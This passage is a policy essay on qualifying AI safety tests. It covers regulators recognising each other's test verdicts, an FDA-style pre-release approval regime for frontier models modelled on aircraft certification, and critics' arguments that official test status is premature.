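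Recognising another regulator's qualification of a test would be a bigger step than accepting a report. If the AI Office qualified a hacking test, California could agree that the test measures what the Office claims, but still set its own threshold and decide what happens when a model crosses it. This would fit with qualifying tests for a specific context of use, because a test accepted for opening an investigation in Brussels is not necessarily good enough to support an auditor's opinion in Illinois.

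Recognition would also spread mistakes. Suppose a reviewer has a one-in-five chance of missing a serious flaw in a test. Two such reviewers working independently would both miss it one time in 25. If the second authority accepts the first one's verdict, the chance stays at one in five and the flawed test affects decisions in both countries. Developers might also apply first wherever the reviewers were most lenient. A sensible compromise would be for the second authority to accept the first one's data but rerun the test on a few models, including at least one released since the original review. The first authority would need to warn the second immediately whenever it withdrew a test.

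### Approval before release

Some proposals would create an authority with the FDA's full power, and *Certified Safe* (2024) develops one in detail. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm can't legally sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments. The proposal is modeled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft.

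Any developer planning to train a model above a large compute threshold would enter the process. Before training, it would apply for authorisation by submitting details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how the model's capabilities will grow, and the regulator would verify its security measures. During training, the regulator would list every requirement for legal release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, someone would run the experiments and check the results against the list. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would set the conditions for its release and the safety measures to maintain afterwards.

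Because the developer and the regulator would agree on the experiments first, the developer could not wait to see a result before deciding how to read it, as OpenAI or Anthropic can with their own thresholds. Each agreement would cover only one model, though, much as FDA's reviewers can accept a drug company's measure for a single trial. A qualified test would let the regulator reuse the agreement. Without one, it would have to settle the same argument with every developer, each time under pressure from a company with a finished product.

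The history of approval regulation also shows why the choice of test matters. In 1937 an American firm sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, that contained a poisonous solvent used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died. The firm's laboratory had tested it only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and at first gave FDA 60 days to reject a drug. It extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA at most 60 days to review a frontier model.

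*Certified Safe* points to American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite more than ten million flights a year. But aircraft certifiers, unlike AI certifiers, can draw on decades of crash investigations to decide what to test. The proposal acknowledges this difference by including, among its five main challenges, writing a complete list of requirements and finding a reliable experiment for each. The other three are companies using a model without permission (for example, internally), the weakness of compute as a filter, and the burden on innovation. Its urgent recommendations include better evaluation methods.

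An approval regulator would therefore need qualified tests more than any other candidate, and would do the most harm with bad ones. If a false negative led it to approve a dangerous model, customers would have an official reason to trust that model. Without good tests, it could only approve models on weak evidence or stop releases altogether. Approval powers would give an authority the first of the five things it needs, but none of the technical ones.

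### The case for waiting

Some people think it is too early to give any AI test official status. AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. Anka Reuel said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An official list of qualified tests could hide that uncertainty.

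Business groups have made a similar argument about auditors. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without clear standards would produce inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not function without audited financial statements. But financial auditors have common accounting rules to apply, and Bennett's point is that AI auditors don't.

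The danger is greatest if people forget the context of use. An advertisement might cite a test qualified only for opening an investigation as proof that a model had "passed" an EU test. California's legislators evidently saw a similar risk, since both new laws require the agency to publish a statement that the state is not endorsing anyone. Official status could also give developers a fixed target to train for and discourage testers from inventing better tests.

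Waiting also has drawbacks, because developers and governments already use these tests to make decisions. Without an authority, each decision-maker picks a test and judges its quality alone, and the public often can't see the reasons for these choices. The critics' argument is also weaker if an authority accepts a test only as a reason to look more closely.

An authority can also be useful without accepting any tests. The AI Office could borrow the first stage of FDA's procedure and invite letters of intent for hacking tests next year, publish what each one lacks and turn them all down. Test developers would then know what evidence to collect, and the Office would learn whether its 60 advisers could judge a test before models become too capable for it.
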